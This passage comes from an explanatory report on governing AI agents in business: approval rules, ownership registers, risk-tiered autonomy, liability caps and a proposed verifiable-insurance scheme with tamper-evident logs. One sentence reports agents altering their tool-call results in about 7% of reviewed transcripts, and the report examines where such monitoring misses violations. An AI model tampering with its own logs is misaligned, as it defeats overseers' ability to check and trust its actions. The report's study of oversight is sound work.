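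This evidence applies best to measures that people carry out, such as reviewing permissions or approving changes, because a manager can tick off a list of 200 permissions as mechanically as a surgical team can tick off a checklist. It applies less well to rules that software enforces, because a program can block an order until the agent has completed every step. Judging the result is also harder for companies than for hospitals, because hospitals record deaths, while silent errors in orders may never be discovered.

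Research on software teams suggests that formal approval can slow work without making it safer. Google's DORA group found no evidence in its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report that teams with more formal approval of software changes had fewer failed changes. Teams with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. But this is a correlation from a survey, and fragile systems may lead organisations to require more approvals.

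### Paperwork or upkeep?

One criticism of governance is that companies can produce documents more easily than they can control their systems. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It argues that real evidence would identify the reviewer, specify what she may decide and when she must step in, and record what happened when the system went wrong. Many mid-sized companies also have a policy on keeping logs but can't prove that it covers their AI systems.

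Requiring approval for changes delays repairs as well as mistakes. If a fault causes 60 wrong orders a day at €50 each, waiting five days for permission to fix it costs €15,000. A company therefore needs a faster route for urgent repairs, with a review afterwards. The owner should also be able to stop the agent without asking anyone.

The case for governance is that technical controls become outdated as suppliers change their file formats, managers change spending limits, and developers release new models. The people responsible for agents also leave or change jobs. If 15% of owners do so each year, 28% of agents will have lost their original owner after two years. The register should therefore assign ownership to a position as well as a person, and require a successor to be named before the person leaves.

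Reviews that check only documents can miss controls that have weakened over time or contain mistakes. A reviewer who read only the stated purpose of PocketOS's access token, for example, would not have learned that it also allowed deletions.

Matching the amount of oversight to the risk answers part of the complaint about slow work. In another of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether it could reverse the mistake, and whether human review was practical:

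| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with sample audits every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to connections between systems | Diagnose the problem, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos, which sells the platform behind the agent, says that the agent replaced a system whose licences cost $121,000 a year, but the case study doesn't report how many requests the agent handled wrongly. Dayos scores access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent lets the wrong person into a confidential folder, withdrawing access two weeks later doesn't undo what that person has read.

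Expiry dates can reduce dependence on diligent staff. If an agent's credentials expire after 90 days unless its owner renews them, an abandoned agent stops by itself. An owner might still renew without looking, or forget to renew an agent that the company needs. But somebody will report a needed agent that stops working, whereas an abandoned agent that keeps placing orders may go unnoticed.

### Who pays when an agent causes damage?

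Suppliers' contracts often leave much of the loss with the customer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites business terms from 2025 that capped OpenAI's and Anthropic's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the manufacturer pays €2,000 a month under such terms, it can recover at most €24,000. A faulty price file that spoils 2,000 orders at €50 each would cost it €100,000 in one day.

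A customer may also need the supplier's logs to prove a claim. Logs within an agent's reach are poor evidence, because agents can change them. In the attack on Hugging Face, investigators found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University propose a system in which the agent's provider puts up money in advance and can't quietly change the records:

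1. The provider makes a promise that a program can check, such as "no payment above €1,000 without approval", and deposits money to back it.
2. Software in the harness records every tool call. After each one, it sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the log so far. It also stores fingerprints regularly on a blockchain, a shared record that neither side can alter.
3. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a bond, which discourages baseless claims.
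4. An independent verifier compares the provider's log with the fingerprints and checks whether the agent kept the promise.
5. If the agent broke it, or the provider can't produce a matching log within three days, the user receives a fixed payment from the deposit.

In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. This average depends heavily on deliberate attacks, where the researchers could write promises against the attackers' known goals and the system detected over 90% of violations. On ordinary customer-service tasks, it detected only 18%, because the agents obtained permission in conversation and left no separate record of it. When the researchers added a tool that recorded permission, detection rose to 60% on these tasks and 79.8% overall. Language models labelled the violations on two of the benchmarks, and people who checked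 samples agreed with 27 of 30 labels on one and 24 of 30 on the other.

Recording a session cost less than one cent, but false alarms could make the promises expensive. With the added records, the system wrongly found a violation in 7.4% of clean runs. Suppose an agent breaks its promise in 10 of 1,000 sessions, and users file a claim whenever the verifier would find a violation. The provider would pay about 8 justified claims and 73 unjustified ones, so it would have to choose its promises carefully. False alarms were rarer on the customer-service tasks, for example, occurring in 1 of 53 clean runs.

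The records could eventually help insurers to price agents' risks. An insurer has to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are. Verified logs from many customers would supply the count of runs that public incident lists lack. Hua and colleagues haven't yet worked out how to set the payments or the size of the deposit. (Their funders include blockchain research programmes with industry partners.)

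Errors with a shared cause are a particular problem for any such fund. In the paper's example, the deposit covers ten payments, so a fault that affected hundreds of customers at once would empty it almost immediately, and later claimants would have to wait for the provider to add money. Losses from wrong data may not qualify at all. For example, if an agent promises to seek approval above €1,000 and an outdated price puts the recorded total below that limit, the log will show that the agent kept its promise.
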